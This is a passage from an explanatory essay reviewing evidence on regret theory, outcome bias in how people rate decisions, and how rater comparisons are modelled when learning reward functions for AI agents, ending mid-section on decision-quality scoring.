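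A simpler explanation is that the convex Q reflects probability weighting. The measurement stage used gambles with two outcomes, where regret aversion and probability weighting can lead to the same answers. The tests for cycles used three outcomes, where the predictions differ. Baillon and colleagues used each student's measurements to predict these choices. Prospect theory predicted 55.9% correctly and regret theory 49.6%, no better than chance. Prospect theory's success rate is modest, but the choices were hard to predict, since expected utility theory treats every one of them as a tie. The result suggests that a convex Q describes a real pattern in people's answers but does not show that regret causes it.

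### Does regret help to explain choices in large datasets?

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, examined how well a few simple rules account for a large set of risky choices. In the main dataset, 686 people made an average of 517 choices each. One rule picks the option whose worst payoff is higher, another picks the option whose most likely payoff is higher, and others draw on salience, disappointment and regret. The regret rule is much coarser than regret theory. It picks the option whose largest forgone gain is smaller, without weighting that gain by its probability, so it resembles Savage's minimax regret.

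Seror assigns each choice to a rule that would have recommended it, concentrating the choices on as few rules as possible. The index is the sum of the rules' squared shares of the choices, so it equals 1 if a single rule fits every choice. It averaged 0.545. Two rules that pick the left or the right option already give 0.517, because one of them fits any choice, so the other six rules add only 0.028. Salience alone accounts for about 40% of that 0.028, salience and the most likely payoff together account for 71%, and including regret raises the figure to 82%. Regret was the third rule in 80% of random splits of the data, but it adds only about 0.003 to the index.

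The index measures how compactly a few rules can describe choices. A high score does not mean that people use those rules or that the rules predict choices well. More than half of people made choices that were more concentrated than prospect theory with random errors would produce. When Seror also allowed for chance in which gambles each person faced, this was true of only 23%.

In a smaller dataset of 139 people, a model in which each person judges payoffs against their own reference point could account for nearly all of the concentration. Some of the possible reference points depend on both options, such as the highest payoff that either option guarantees. Baillon and colleagues also suggest that comparing the options may influence the reference point in prospect theory. If so, the rejected option could matter even without regret aversion.

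## Do people feel regret, expect it and choose to avoid it?

A convex Q need not come from regret, so the psychology behind regret theory needs separate tests. According to the theory, people feel worse when the rejected option would have paid more, expect this feeling before they choose, and choose partly to avoid it, but each of these claims could be true without the next.

### How the forgone outcome changes a feeling

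In *Emotion-based choice* (1999), the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Alan Schwartz and Ilana Ritov asked people to judge the pleasure of winning or losing money in gambles. In their account, pleasure depends on the amount won or lost, what else the chosen gamble could have paid, and what the rejected gamble paid. They proposed that people choose the option they expect to give them the most pleasure on average.

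Levens, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *What might have been?*, used this account to analyse the ratings of 26 healthy people. Each made 84 choices between two gambles, with wins and losses of $8 or $32. Two spinners then showed the results of both gambles, and the participant rated her feelings from −50 (extremely unhappy) to 50 (extremely happy). The equation that best fitted the ratings was

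rating = 4.05 + 0.47x + 0.05D + 0.14C

Here x is the money won or lost, D compares x with the chosen gamble's other possible result, and C compares x with the result of the gamble not chosen. C is the dollar difference between those two results multiplied by the surprise, which is one minus the probability of that pair of results.

Suppose someone wins $8 and each spinner had an even chance of stopping where it did, so the surprise is 0.75. If the rejected gamble won $32, the comparison lowers her rating by 2.5 points. If the rejected gamble lost $32, the comparison raises it by 4.2 points. That 6.7-point difference is about as large as the direct effect of winning another $14.

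In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect in 18 healthy people who could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs. In some blocks, people saw only the result of the gamble they had chosen, and in others they also saw the result of the one they had rejected. Losing 50 felt very bad when the rejected gamble won 200, but people were almost indifferent to the same loss when the rejected gamble lost 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy if they had missed 200. People also sweated more, a sign of emotional arousal, when they saw that the rejected gamble had done better than when they saw only that their own gamble could have done better.

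These ratings are good evidence that forgone outcomes affect feelings, but the feelings do not follow regret theory's formula. Regret in that formula depends only on the two outcomes, whereas in the equation above it also depends on surprise. Missing $24 lowers the rating by 2.5 points when each result had an even chance, but by only 1.2 points when each had an 80% chance.

A bigger problem is how regret grows with the amount missed. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov's results suggest diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar missed hurts less than the one before. Regret aversion requires each further dollar to hurt more. If people chose according to feelings with diminishing sensitivity, several small regrets would outweigh one large one, and they would prefer frequent wins, as some of Loewenfeld's participants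 did.

### Patients who report less regret

Camille and colleagues also tested five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the result of the gamble they had rejected did not affect their ratings. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reported normal regret.

The healthy participants won 367 francs on average, while the patients with orbitofrontal damage lost 110. Camille and colleagues concluded that the patients did not feel regret and so could not learn to avoid it.

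The earnings are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenters arranged the results so that the gamble with the higher expected value won less often than the other. They did this to make negative emotions common enough to study, but it meant that someone who sensibly relied on the displayed odds could lose money.

Levens and colleagues later compared damage to two neighbouring regions. They counted how often people chose the better gamble in pairs where one had both a higher expected value and less risk:

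| Group | Participants | Effect of the forgone outcome on feelings | Choices of the better gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 26 | Clear | 77% |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 5 | Similar to healthy group | 64% |
| Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 7 | Similar to healthy group | 48% |
| Damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex | 6 | Weaker than in healthy group | 66% |

The ventromedial patients reported normal regret but chose badly. The lateral patients reported less regret, yet their choices did not differ significantly from those of healthy people. Levens and colleagues had expected both groups to report less regret.

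Levens and colleagues suggest that the patients in the 2004 study may have had damage in both regions, with damage to one reducing their regret and damage to the other impairing their choices. That would explain why the two problems occurred together even if neither caused the other. But the groups are so small that one or two unusual patients could change the result, and the difference in regret when the two patient groups were compared directly was only borderline significant. Levens and colleagues also warn that their task did not measure expected regret or learning, so the lateral patients might have done worse in a task that required them to learn from missed opportunities.

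Researchers can use electrical stimulation to test the role of the orbitofrontal cortex in people without brain damage. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), participants reported less regret after one form of stimulation over this region than after a sham treatment. This supports a role for the region in feeling regret, but provides little evidence about whether the feeling guides choice.

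### Does regret change the next choice?

*Regret and its avoidance* (Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues, 2005) reports brain scans of 15 healthy people doing a similar gambling task. In half of the trials, the computer chose for them, so they weren't responsible for the result. When people had chosen for themselves and saw both results, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose with the amount they had missed out on. Before later choices, activity in the same region and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, rose with the regret they had accumulated. As the experiment went on, people also made more choices that Coricelli and colleagues classified as avoiding regret.

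A brain scan can show that a region responds to money a person missed out on, but not that people need the region to feel regret. The patients with ventromedial damage who reported normal regret suggest that at least part of this area is not essential for feeling it.

The evidence about choices depends on how the researchers defined regret avoidance. Both Camille and colleagues and Coricelli and colleagues tested whether people's choices followed expected value and a second quantity, which they called anticipated regret. If x₁ and y₁ are the best and worst results of gamble 1, and x₂ and y₂ are those of gamble 2, the second quantity is

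r = |y₂ − x₁| − |y₁ − x₂|

A positive r is supposed to mean that gamble 1 carries less potential regret. In both studies, healthy people's choices depended on r as well as expected value. The patients' choices depended on expected value alone.

This r is not regret theory's weighted sum over states, since it contains no probabilities. It is also hard to distinguish from a simpler influence. Unless one gamble's worst result is better than the other's best, the formula reduces to

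r = (x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂)

so r just compares the total of the payoffs shown on each gamble, ignoring the odds. Suppose gamble 1 has a 20% chance of winning 200 and otherwise loses 50, while gamble 2 has an 80% chance of winning 50 and otherwise loses 50. Gamble 2 has the higher expected value, 30 against 0, but r is 150 in favour of gamble 1.

Someone who felt no regret could make the same choice if she treated the probabilities as more equal than they are. With weights of 32% and 68% in place of 20% and 80%, gamble 1 is worth 30 to her and gamble 2 is worth 18. Such weights are typical of prospect theory, so these analyses are ambiguous in the same way as the measurements of Q.

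The blocks in which people saw only their own result could have helped to separate the explanations. In those blocks, r should matter less if regret explains people's choices, but not if probability weighting does. However, Camille and colleagues fitted their model only to the blocks that showed both results, and Coricelli and colleagues left r out when they analysed the blocks that showed only one. Healthy participants in the 2004 study earned much more when they saw both results (297 francs, compared with 69), while the patients did not. This could be due to regret, but seeing both results also gave people twice as much information about outcomes that the experimenters had arranged.

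People sometimes repeat a choice they have just regretted. In *A Role for the Striatum in Regret-related Choice Repetition* (Nicolle, Bach and colleagues, 2011), 20 people repeatedly bet 10p or 50p on the colour of a card, with an even chance of winning. They could regret betting 50p when they lost, or 10p when they won, because the other bet would have left them better off. Early in the task, they tended to repeat bets that had just led to regret, particularly after losing 50p, as though trying to win the money back. This tendency later faded, and it did not appear when the computer had chosen the bet.

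Other people change their choices after regret. *Social comparison modulates the neural responses to regret and subsequent risk-taking behavior* (2018) cites an experiment in which participants who had missed out by being cautious tended to take more risk on the next trial. In both experiments people became bolder after regret, which does not fit a general rule that regret makes people cautious.

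### People expect more regret than they feel

In regret theory, people act on the regret they expect, which may differ from what they later feel. Daniel Gilbert, Carey Morewedge, Jane Risen and Timothy Wilson compared the two in 2004. In one study, students predicted that they would feel much more regret after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. Among students who actually lost, the difference was smaller. In further studies, subway riders overestimated how much worse it would feel to miss a train narrowly than by a wide margin.

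Gilbert and colleagues argued that people make this error because they underestimate how good they are at avoiding self-blame. They concluded that someone who pays to avoid future regret may be buying emotional insurance she does not need. An exaggerated expectation of regret can still influence a decision, so the finding does not count against regret theory as a description of choice. But it weakens Loomes and Sugden's defence of such choices as rational, because the person may be giving up money to avoid regret she would hardly have felt.

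The formula also leaves out how close someone came to a better result. Someone who narrowly loses a contest has missed the same prize as someone who loses badly, so regret theory assigns them the same regret. But people expect the narrow loser to feel more regret, because the better result seems easier to imagine after a near miss.

People also expect a bad outcome to cause more regret when it follows from acting than from doing nothing. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who would each have been $1,200 better off with a different stock. One had considered switching to the better stock but kept what he had, and the other had owned the better stock and switched out of it. Of the people asked, 92% said the investor who had switched would feel more regret. Both investors have the same outcome and the same forgone outcome, so regret theory again predicts no difference.

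Yet Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in 1994 that when people look back on their lives, about three quarters of those surveyed regret most what they failed to do. They proposed that regret about actions is stronger at first but fades, while regret about inaction lasts. To test this, they described two students who were unhappy at their universities, one after transferring and the other after deciding to stay. About three quarters of people expected the student who transferred to feel more regret in the short term, but a majority expected the one who stayed to feel more in the long run.

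In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated several of these studies with nearly 1,000 online participants, and their results broadly supported the change over time. In the studies that use stories, the two people's situations are similar, but participants have to predict how strangers would feel. In the surveys, people report real regrets, but the things they did and the things they failed to do differ in many other ways, including how important they were. Regret theory cannot capture regret with a single function of two payoffs if the feeling also depends on whether someone acted and how much time has passed.

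### Hiding the forgone outcome

An experimenter can test whether people choose in order to avoid regret by keeping the gambles the same and varying only whether people will learn the forgone outcome. In *Ignorance is bliss*, Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023) model why this should matter. A safe option has a utility of 1, and a risky one has a utility of U with probability α and 0 otherwise. If the chooser sees that she has missed something better, she loses κ times the difference in utility. The model assumes that she gains nothing from seeing that she has avoided something worse.

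If she will see the risky option's result whatever she chooses, either choice can lead to regret. The expected regrets offset each other in such a way that she takes the risk whenever

αU ≥ 1

just as she would without regret. If she will see that result only by taking the risk, the safe option protects her completely, and she takes the risk only when

αU ≥ 1 + κ(1 − α)

With an even chance of success and κ = 0.5, the prize must be worth at least 2 in the first case and 2.5 in the second for her to take the risk. If it is worth 2.2, she takes the risk when she will see the result whatever she chooses, and chooses the safe option when doing so lets her avoid seeing it. An outcome-only theory predicts the same choice in both cases.

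In this example, hiding the result can only make people more cautious. Marcel Zeelenberg, Jane Beattie, Joop van der Pligt and Nanne de Vries (1996) designed a test that could push people either way. They offered two gambles that were about equally attractive, one riskier than the other. Participants knew that they would see the result of the gamble they chose. Some also knew that they would see the riskier gamble's result in any case, and others that they would see the safer gamble's result in any case:

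| Result she will see in any case | What she sees if she picks the safer gamble | What she sees if she picks the riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | Both results | Only the riskier gamble's result |
| Safer gamble | Only the safer gamble's result | Both results |

She can avoid finding out what she missed by picking the riskier gamble in the top row and the safer gamble in the bottom row. Someone who wants to avoid regret should therefore lean towards the gamble whose result she will see either way. People's choices moved in both directions, so a general dislike of risk cannot explain the results.

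Curiosity cannot explain these findings either, because a curious person would choose the gamble that let her see both results. Attention is a more plausible explanation, since telling people that they will see the riskier gamble's result may simply draw more attention to that gamble. An experimenter could check this by mentioning both gambles equally often, or by telling people about a result that would not show what they had missed.

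Krähmer and Stone describe several other experiments in which people became more willing to take a risk if they would see how it turned out. These included a gambling task, a negotiation and an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The exception was a 1991 study of how people report their income for tax, in which expecting to see the outcome made no difference.

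### Lotteries and auctions

The Dutch Postcode Lottery is a natural version of this test. It draws a postcode, and people who live there win if they have a ticket. Someone who didn't buy one can still find out from her neighbours that she would have won. In the Dutch State Lottery, someone without a ticket has no number to check.

Krähmer and Stone report a 2004 finding by Zeelenberg and Pieters that anticipated regret predicted whether people played the Postcode Lottery but not whether they played the State Lottery. This difference is consistent with people buying tickets partly to avoid learning that they missed a prize.

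Regret aversion can also make a lottery ticket attractive. Gollier (2016) shows in *Explaining rank-dependent utility with regret and rejoicing* that the attraction grows as the prize becomes larger and less likely.

The comparison between the lotteries is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned people to one or the other. People may also buy a ticket to avoid envying a neighbour who wins, or to avoid being the only household on the street without one. Both motives are stronger in the Postcode Lottery, and people might describe either as regret.

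Auctions give researchers more control. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. A losing bidder who learns the winning bid may regret not bidding more if she could have won at a price she was happy to pay. Expecting this regret should make her bid more. A winner who learns the second-highest bid may regret paying more than she needed to, and expecting this should make her bid less.

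Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay tested both predictions in 2007 by telling bidders in advance what they would learn after the auction. As the theory predicted, people bid more when they expected to learn the winning bid after losing. The theory also predicted that people would bid less when they expected to learn the second-highest bid after winning, but they did not.

Later experiments cast doubt on that half too. In 2015 Peter Katuščák, Fabio Michelucci and Miroslav Zajíček varied the feedback in similar auctions and found no systematic effect on average bids, so the 2007 result is not a firm basis for explaining why people bid too much in auctions. Bidders may think mainly about winning, and a sentence about feedback may not make regret vivid enough to change their bids.

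### Choosing not to know

Cerrone and colleagues looked for regret more directly, by testing whether people would make an effort to avoid learning what they had missed. They offered online participants £3.50 for certain or a 20% chance of £10. The gamble depended on the colour of a ball that had already been drawn for each participant and hidden in a box. Most people took the £3.50, and could then either see the ball's colour or keep it hidden by copying out a code of 20 random characters.

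Of the 757 people who faced this second choice, 110 (14.5%) copied the code. The money was already settled, so a theory based only on outcomes can't explain why they did. Salience theory doesn't explain it either, since this is close to the test Herweg and Müller proposed for telling regret from salience.

In the next part of the experiment, Cerrone and colleagues paired participants, who could avoid learning their own result only if their partner also chose not to learn. Among the code-copiers who expected their partner to choose ignorance, 56 of 61 tried to avoid the result. Among those who expected their partner to want to know, 26 of 46 did. Many people evidently stopped trying when they thought the effort would be wasted, which suggests that they cared about the information and had not simply misunderstood the task.

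The 14.5% figure is an unreliable measure of how common regret is. Just before the choice, participants had to say how they would feel if they learned that the £10 ball had come up, and this question may have made some of them think about regret. Others may have dreaded the answer but looked anyway because they were curious. Half of the people who chose to see their result also wanted to know their partner's age, compared with a quarter of those who chose not to see their result. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes research suggesting that people have a strong urge to find out what they missed, even though the answer can make them feel worse.

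### Why feedback effects do not confirm the formula

The feedback experiments support regret as a motive better than the brain studies do, because they change what people will find out without changing what they can win. When this changes people's choices, those choices must depend on something besides the payoffs and their probabilities. Avoiding regret is the most natural explanation, especially for people who work to keep a result hidden after their payment is settled.

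But a person can respond to feedback in this way without being regret averse. Suppose she loses b units of utility for every unit by which her result falls short of the rejected option's, and gains a units for every unit by which it exceeds it. If she sees the results of both options, Q(z) = (1 + a + b)z. This is a straight line, so she chooses as expected utility theory predicts.

Now let her choose between the safe option and the risky one from Cerrone and colleagues' example, with αU = 1 so that the two have the same expected utility. If playing safe will hide the risky option's result, taking the risk is worse by

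(b − a)(1 − α)

so she plays safe whenever regret affects her more than rejoicing does. If the two feelings are equally strong, hiding the result makes no difference. The feedback effect here depends on the gap between a and b, whereas a pairing effect depends on whether Q is curved.

This makes the evidence more consistent than it first appears. Krähmer and Stone cite several studies, including those of Mellers and Camille, in which regret was stronger than rejoicing, so we should expect feedback to affect choices. Participants in Loewenfeld's experiments always learned the result that determined their payment, and under that condition the choices of someone with a linear Q show no sign of regret. Many of the participants may therefore have wanted to avoid regret, even though the experiments found no regret aversion.

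The original theory also can't predict how people respond to hidden results without an extra assumption. Its state-by-state formula compares two outcomes, and a person who never learns one of them has nothing definite to compare with the other. Cerrone and colleagues assume that she feels no regret in that case. Bell, in a later version of his theory, assumed that she compares her result with the average of the gamble she cannot see. A feedback experiment tests one of these assumptions together with the strength of regret, so it doesn't settle whether people are regret averse.

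## When people rate a finished decision, does the result sway them?

Baron and Hershey found that people rate someone else's decision as better or worse because of a result the decision-maker could not have foreseen, a tendency called outcome bias.

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated decisions in 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read two versions of the case, several cases apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind it.

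Participants rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. When the man made the same decision himself, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should consider the results when rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, and all four showed the bias.

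The students might have suspected that a patient died because the surgeon was clumsy. In a later experiment, the physician only made the decision and other hospital staff operated. Participants also learned that they had all the relevant information the physician had. Even among people who said that results should not count, success raised the rating by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. They also expected the physicians with good results to be more competent in future. Some of those who thought results should count treated luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

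### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 online participants, after registering their plan in advance. Each person saw only one version:

| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

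These effects are large by the usual standards of psychology. The procedure may explain part of their size, because participants had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision. That check could have drawn their attention to the result or led them to think it should matter.

The replication differs on what people think they should do. Most participants did not reject taking the outcome into account. Only 44 said that they should not, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Those 44 still rated the successful decision higher, by 1.71 to 0.96, so the bias does appear in people who reject it in principle. Some of the others may have understood "the outcome" to include what could have happened, which a good decision-maker does have to consider.

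*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included the same case. People rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average after a success and 0.88 after a death, and the gap was similar in a later wave of the survey. The version in which the patient died appears to have stated a lower risk of death, 2% instead of 8%. If so, people gave the lower rating to the decision that had better odds when the physician made it.

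The evidence is less consistent for moral judgements. In 2010 Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported that chance results affected people's judgements of how ethical a decision was, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce the effect in its main planned analysis.

There is little evidence about how people rate decisions by AI systems. In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), participants judged police decisions that involved either an algorithm or only a human officer. They considered the decisions fairer when the result was good, and this effect did not differ detectably between the two kinds of decision. But fairness is not the same as decision quality, and participants may have taken a good result as a sign that the police had good grounds for acting.

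### Ratings also depend on the forgone outcome

Baron and Hershey's gambling cases leave less room for doubt about what the decision-maker knew, because a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble. Forty participants rated them on the scale from −30 to 30. For the man choosing between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, the average ratings were:

| Decision | Gamble wins or would have won | Gamble loses or would have lost |
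|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The top row shows ordinary outcome bias. In the bottom row, the man receives $200 both times, but people rated his decision higher when the gamble he turned down would have lost.

Across four such pairs of gambles, the result of a gamble the person took changed the rating by 9.9 points on average, and the result of a gamble he turned down changed it by 5.0. The sums at stake were the same in both comparisons, so a dollar forgone counted about half as much as a dollar received. The raters therefore fell between judging only by the payoff, which would give the forgone dollar no weight, and judging only by the difference between the two options, which would give both dollars equal weight.

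Raters scored even the winning gambler below the man who took the $200, although the gamble was worth $40 more on average. This is not necessarily a bias, because a cautious person can believe that a certain $200 is the better choice, as many people do in Allais's problems. Outcome bias is easier to establish because it involves one decision with two different results, so the rater's attitude to risk cannot explain why the rating changes with the result.

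Baron and Hershey also tested whether a result sways people by drawing their attention to the arguments it supports. A death on the operating table, for example, might make the 8% risk seem more important. They asked people to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. When a physician had decided on surgery, people gave more weight to the favourable arguments after a success, but there was no clear effect when the patient had decided. Attention therefore explains at most part of the bias.

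### When a result is evidence

It is often sensible to judge a decision by its result. Suppose that half of all advisers are careful and give advice that succeeds 80% of the time, while the other half are careless and succeed 40% of the time. If a client knows only that the advice succeeded, the probability that her adviser was careful is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3

If the advice failed, the probability is

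0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4

The client is right to think better of the successful adviser. But if she watched him work and already knows that he was careful, her estimate of his care should be the same whether the advice succeeds or fails.

A test of outcome bias therefore has to give the rater everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. People rarely have all that information outside the laboratory, so judging by results may serve them well. *A normative theory of luck* points out that copying the most successful people can be a reasonable shortcut, because they may be better than others as well as luckier.

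People sometimes draw the wrong inference even when results are informative. In *By chance or by choice?*, participants saw a group's outcome but not what its decision-maker had chosen. They attributed good outcomes to luck more than probability justified, but they interpreted bad outcomes about correctly. Decision-makers therefore got less credit for good results than blame for bad ones.

In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, sound inference and outcome bias would push ratings in opposite directions. Another student picks a deck of cards, and both students win $20 if the next card is red. One deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other is a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. The student starts with the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake if the first card was red, because the mystery deck then probably contains more red cards than black.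 Switching is wise if the first card was black, so the student who lost on the first card made the better second choice.

Participants nevertheless preferred to rely on the winner. Of the 29 who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

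### Rewarding and punishing luck

No money depends on a rating, so participants might not think hard about it. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) tested whether people also reward luck with real money. One student, the chooser, picked either a lottery or a safe sum for another, the recipient. Everyone then watched the roll of a four-sided die that settled the lottery. The recipient could give up to $15 of the experimenters' money to the chooser and a third student picked at random, but could not keep the rest.

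When the chooser had picked the lottery, recipients paid him $4.42 more after a win than after a loss, controlling for the size of their own payoff and the appeal of the option. When he had picked the safe sum, they paid him $1.67 more if the lottery would have lost than if it would have won, although their own payoff was the same. Recipients gave the third student more when they gave the chooser less, so they were holding the chooser responsible rather than cutting payments to everyone when disappointed.

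Recipients rewarded good decisions as well as good luck. For each extra dollar of expected value that the chosen option had over the rejected one, they gave the chooser about half a dollar more.

In two further versions, the recipients had to pay part or all of the cost of the reward. The reward for a safe choice that turned out by luck to be the better one fell to $0.79 when each dollar cost the recipient a dollar, and to $1.07 when it cost a third of a dollar. The reward did not shrink over 25 rounds.

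Gurdal and colleagues argue that people are applying a rule that makes sense in more familiar situations. Suppose an adviser can work out whether a gamble is promising, but his client can't see how hard he tries. If she pays him the same whatever happens, he has no reason to make the effort. She can give him one by paying a bonus only when his choice does better than the alternative, with b₁ for a gamble that wins and b₂ for a safe choice when the gamble would have lost. If the gamble wins with probability p, an adviser who makes no effort can expect p × b₁ from always gambling and (1 − p) × b₂ from always playing safe. The best contract makes these equal, so

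b₁ / b₂ = (1 − p) / p

For a gamble with a 25% chance of winning, the bonus for a win should be three times the bonus for a safe choice that turns out well. In the main experiment, the ratio between the two average payments fell as the chance of winning the gamble rose. The evidence for this pattern was weaker when recipients had to pay.

Under such a contract, the client withholds the bonus from an unlucky adviser even if she is sure he worked hard, because otherwise the promise of a bonus would not motivate anyone. This is a good defence of a policy of blaming people for bad outcomes, but the payment is still not an accurate measure of how good a particular decision was. The chooser in the experiment also had no hidden information to find.

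Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, let players see how much effort a helper had made for them. A player won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the helper could buy her up to four more for $0.50 each. She always saw how many he had bought, and could then take up to $4 away from him at a cost of $0.25 per dollar.

Each extra number the helper bought reduced the punishment by $0.36, while a lucky roll reduced it by $0.67. The roll, which he could not control, therefore had nearly as much effect as buying two extra numbers.

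Disappointment at losing $6 cannot fully explain this. Brownback and Kuhn had 99 online participants with no stake in the roll decide on punishments for helpers, and relative to their response to effort, these outsiders were as biased as the players. Another 100 people saw what a helper had done in one round and earned a bonus if they correctly guessed how many numbers he bought on average over all 13 rounds. Their guesses were 0.16 higher when the roll had been lucky. This is an error of inference, because the roll contained no information about the helper beyond how many numbers he had bought. It suggests that people see lucky helpers as harder workers in general.

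Such errors can make incentives less effective. Helpers who had bought fewer than four numbers bought slightly more in the round after players punished them, but those who had already bought all four bought fewer.

Loewenfeld has proposed a model in which outcome bias can also reward the wrong choice. In this model, an agent who earns a bonus whenever his choice beats the alternative does best by picking the option that wins more often, even if it is much worse on average.

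### What reduces the effect

The simplest remedy is to collect the rating before the rater knows the result. In another version of Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, players chose the punishment before they saw the roll, so luck could not influence them. Each extra number reduced the punishment by $0.57, compared with $0.36 when they saw the roll first. The difference was borderline significant, but it suggests that knowing the result can also distract people from effort.

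Most people do not choose this remedy for themselves. When players could decide whether to see the roll first, about 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost $0.25. Helpers understood the bias better. When they controlled the information, they showed the player 85% of lucky rolls but only 46% of unlucky ones, and 64% were willing to pay to show a lucky roll. An organisation that wants unbiased ratings therefore has to withhold results itself rather than leave that choice to the raters or the people they are rating.

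Having people compare the same decision with different results also reduces the effect of the result. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, participants gave both versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* also notes that the effect is smaller when each person rates both versions. This fits the larger gap in the replication, where nobody saw both versions, although the two studies differed in other ways. The remedy is useful when the decisions are recognisably the same. If a rater compares a lost gamble with a safe choice, she has no earlier answer to repeat, and the results may be the most obvious difference between the two choices.

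Drawing attention to the reasons for a decision may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and colleagues in which the bias was weaker when people considered the decision-makers' intentions before rating them. Instructions alone are less reliable, since Baron and Hershey told people to judge the thinking behind a decision and still found the bias. In 2025 Brownback registered an experiment on whether punishment depends on how people learn about events outside an agent's control.

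### How a good bet can lose to a safe choice

In the coin example, the risky action is the better decision by only half a point, so very little outcome bias is enough to put it below the safe one when it loses. Suppose a rater starts from the decision-quality score and adds a fraction w of the points received. Her marks are:

| Case | Mark |
|---|---|
| Risky; the gamble wins | 11w |
| Risky; the gamble loses | −10w |
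| Safe | −0.5 |

The losing gamble gets a lower mark than the safe choice whenever w is greater than 0.05. If she also gives forgone points half the weight of points received, as Baron and Hershey's participants roughly did, her mark for a safe player who avoided a loss rises by another 5w. The losing gamble then gets the lower mark whenever w is greater than about 0.03.

How much this matters depends on what raters report. If many raters give numerical marks and someone averages them, good and bad luck nearly cancel out. With the marks in the table, the risky action averages 0.5w and the safe one −0.5, so the better decision still scores higher. But if raters say only which action was better, their answers don't record how much better it was. With any w above 0.05, they choose the risky action when it wins and the safe action when it loses. Each action is then chosen in half of the comparisons,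 and the answers can't be used to tell that one decision was better.

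## Reward or regret: two models of how people compare an agent's behaviour

When raters pick the better of two examples of an AI system's behaviour, what a developer can learn from their choices depends on whether the raters judge by reward or by decision quality.

### Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Writing a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well is hard, but most people can tell when the robot is doing it badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore used people's comparisons to train agents. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or said that they could not compare them. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers while the agent practised maximising it, and the raters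 continued to compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do consecutive backflips.

Each clip is a segment, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards in it. For any candidate reward function r, the probability that a rater prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ is

P = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

where logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the better segment a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, turning the gap between two players into a chance of winning.

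A computer then adjusts r to make the answers people gave as likely as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the answers. An answer with a predicted probability of 73% adds 0.31 to this sum and one with 27% adds 1.31, so the fit improves when r ranks segments as the raters did. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so in their version the predicted probability never exceeds 95%.

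The partial return model is easy to use because the score depends only on the rewards within the segment. Neither the rater nor the developer has to know how the task continues or how well the agent could have done. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still find the model appealing because it is simple and much research builds on it.

The partial return model's weakness is that a short clip usually starts and stops in the middle of a task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their clips generally began in different situations, which made people's answers harder to interpret. The model also ignores the situation in which a clip ends. In a chess game where only winning counts, every stretch before the final move has a partial return of zero, even one in which a player loses her queen.

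### Scoring the decisions instead

Knox and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with a measure of how good the agent's decisions were. They build it from three standard quantities:

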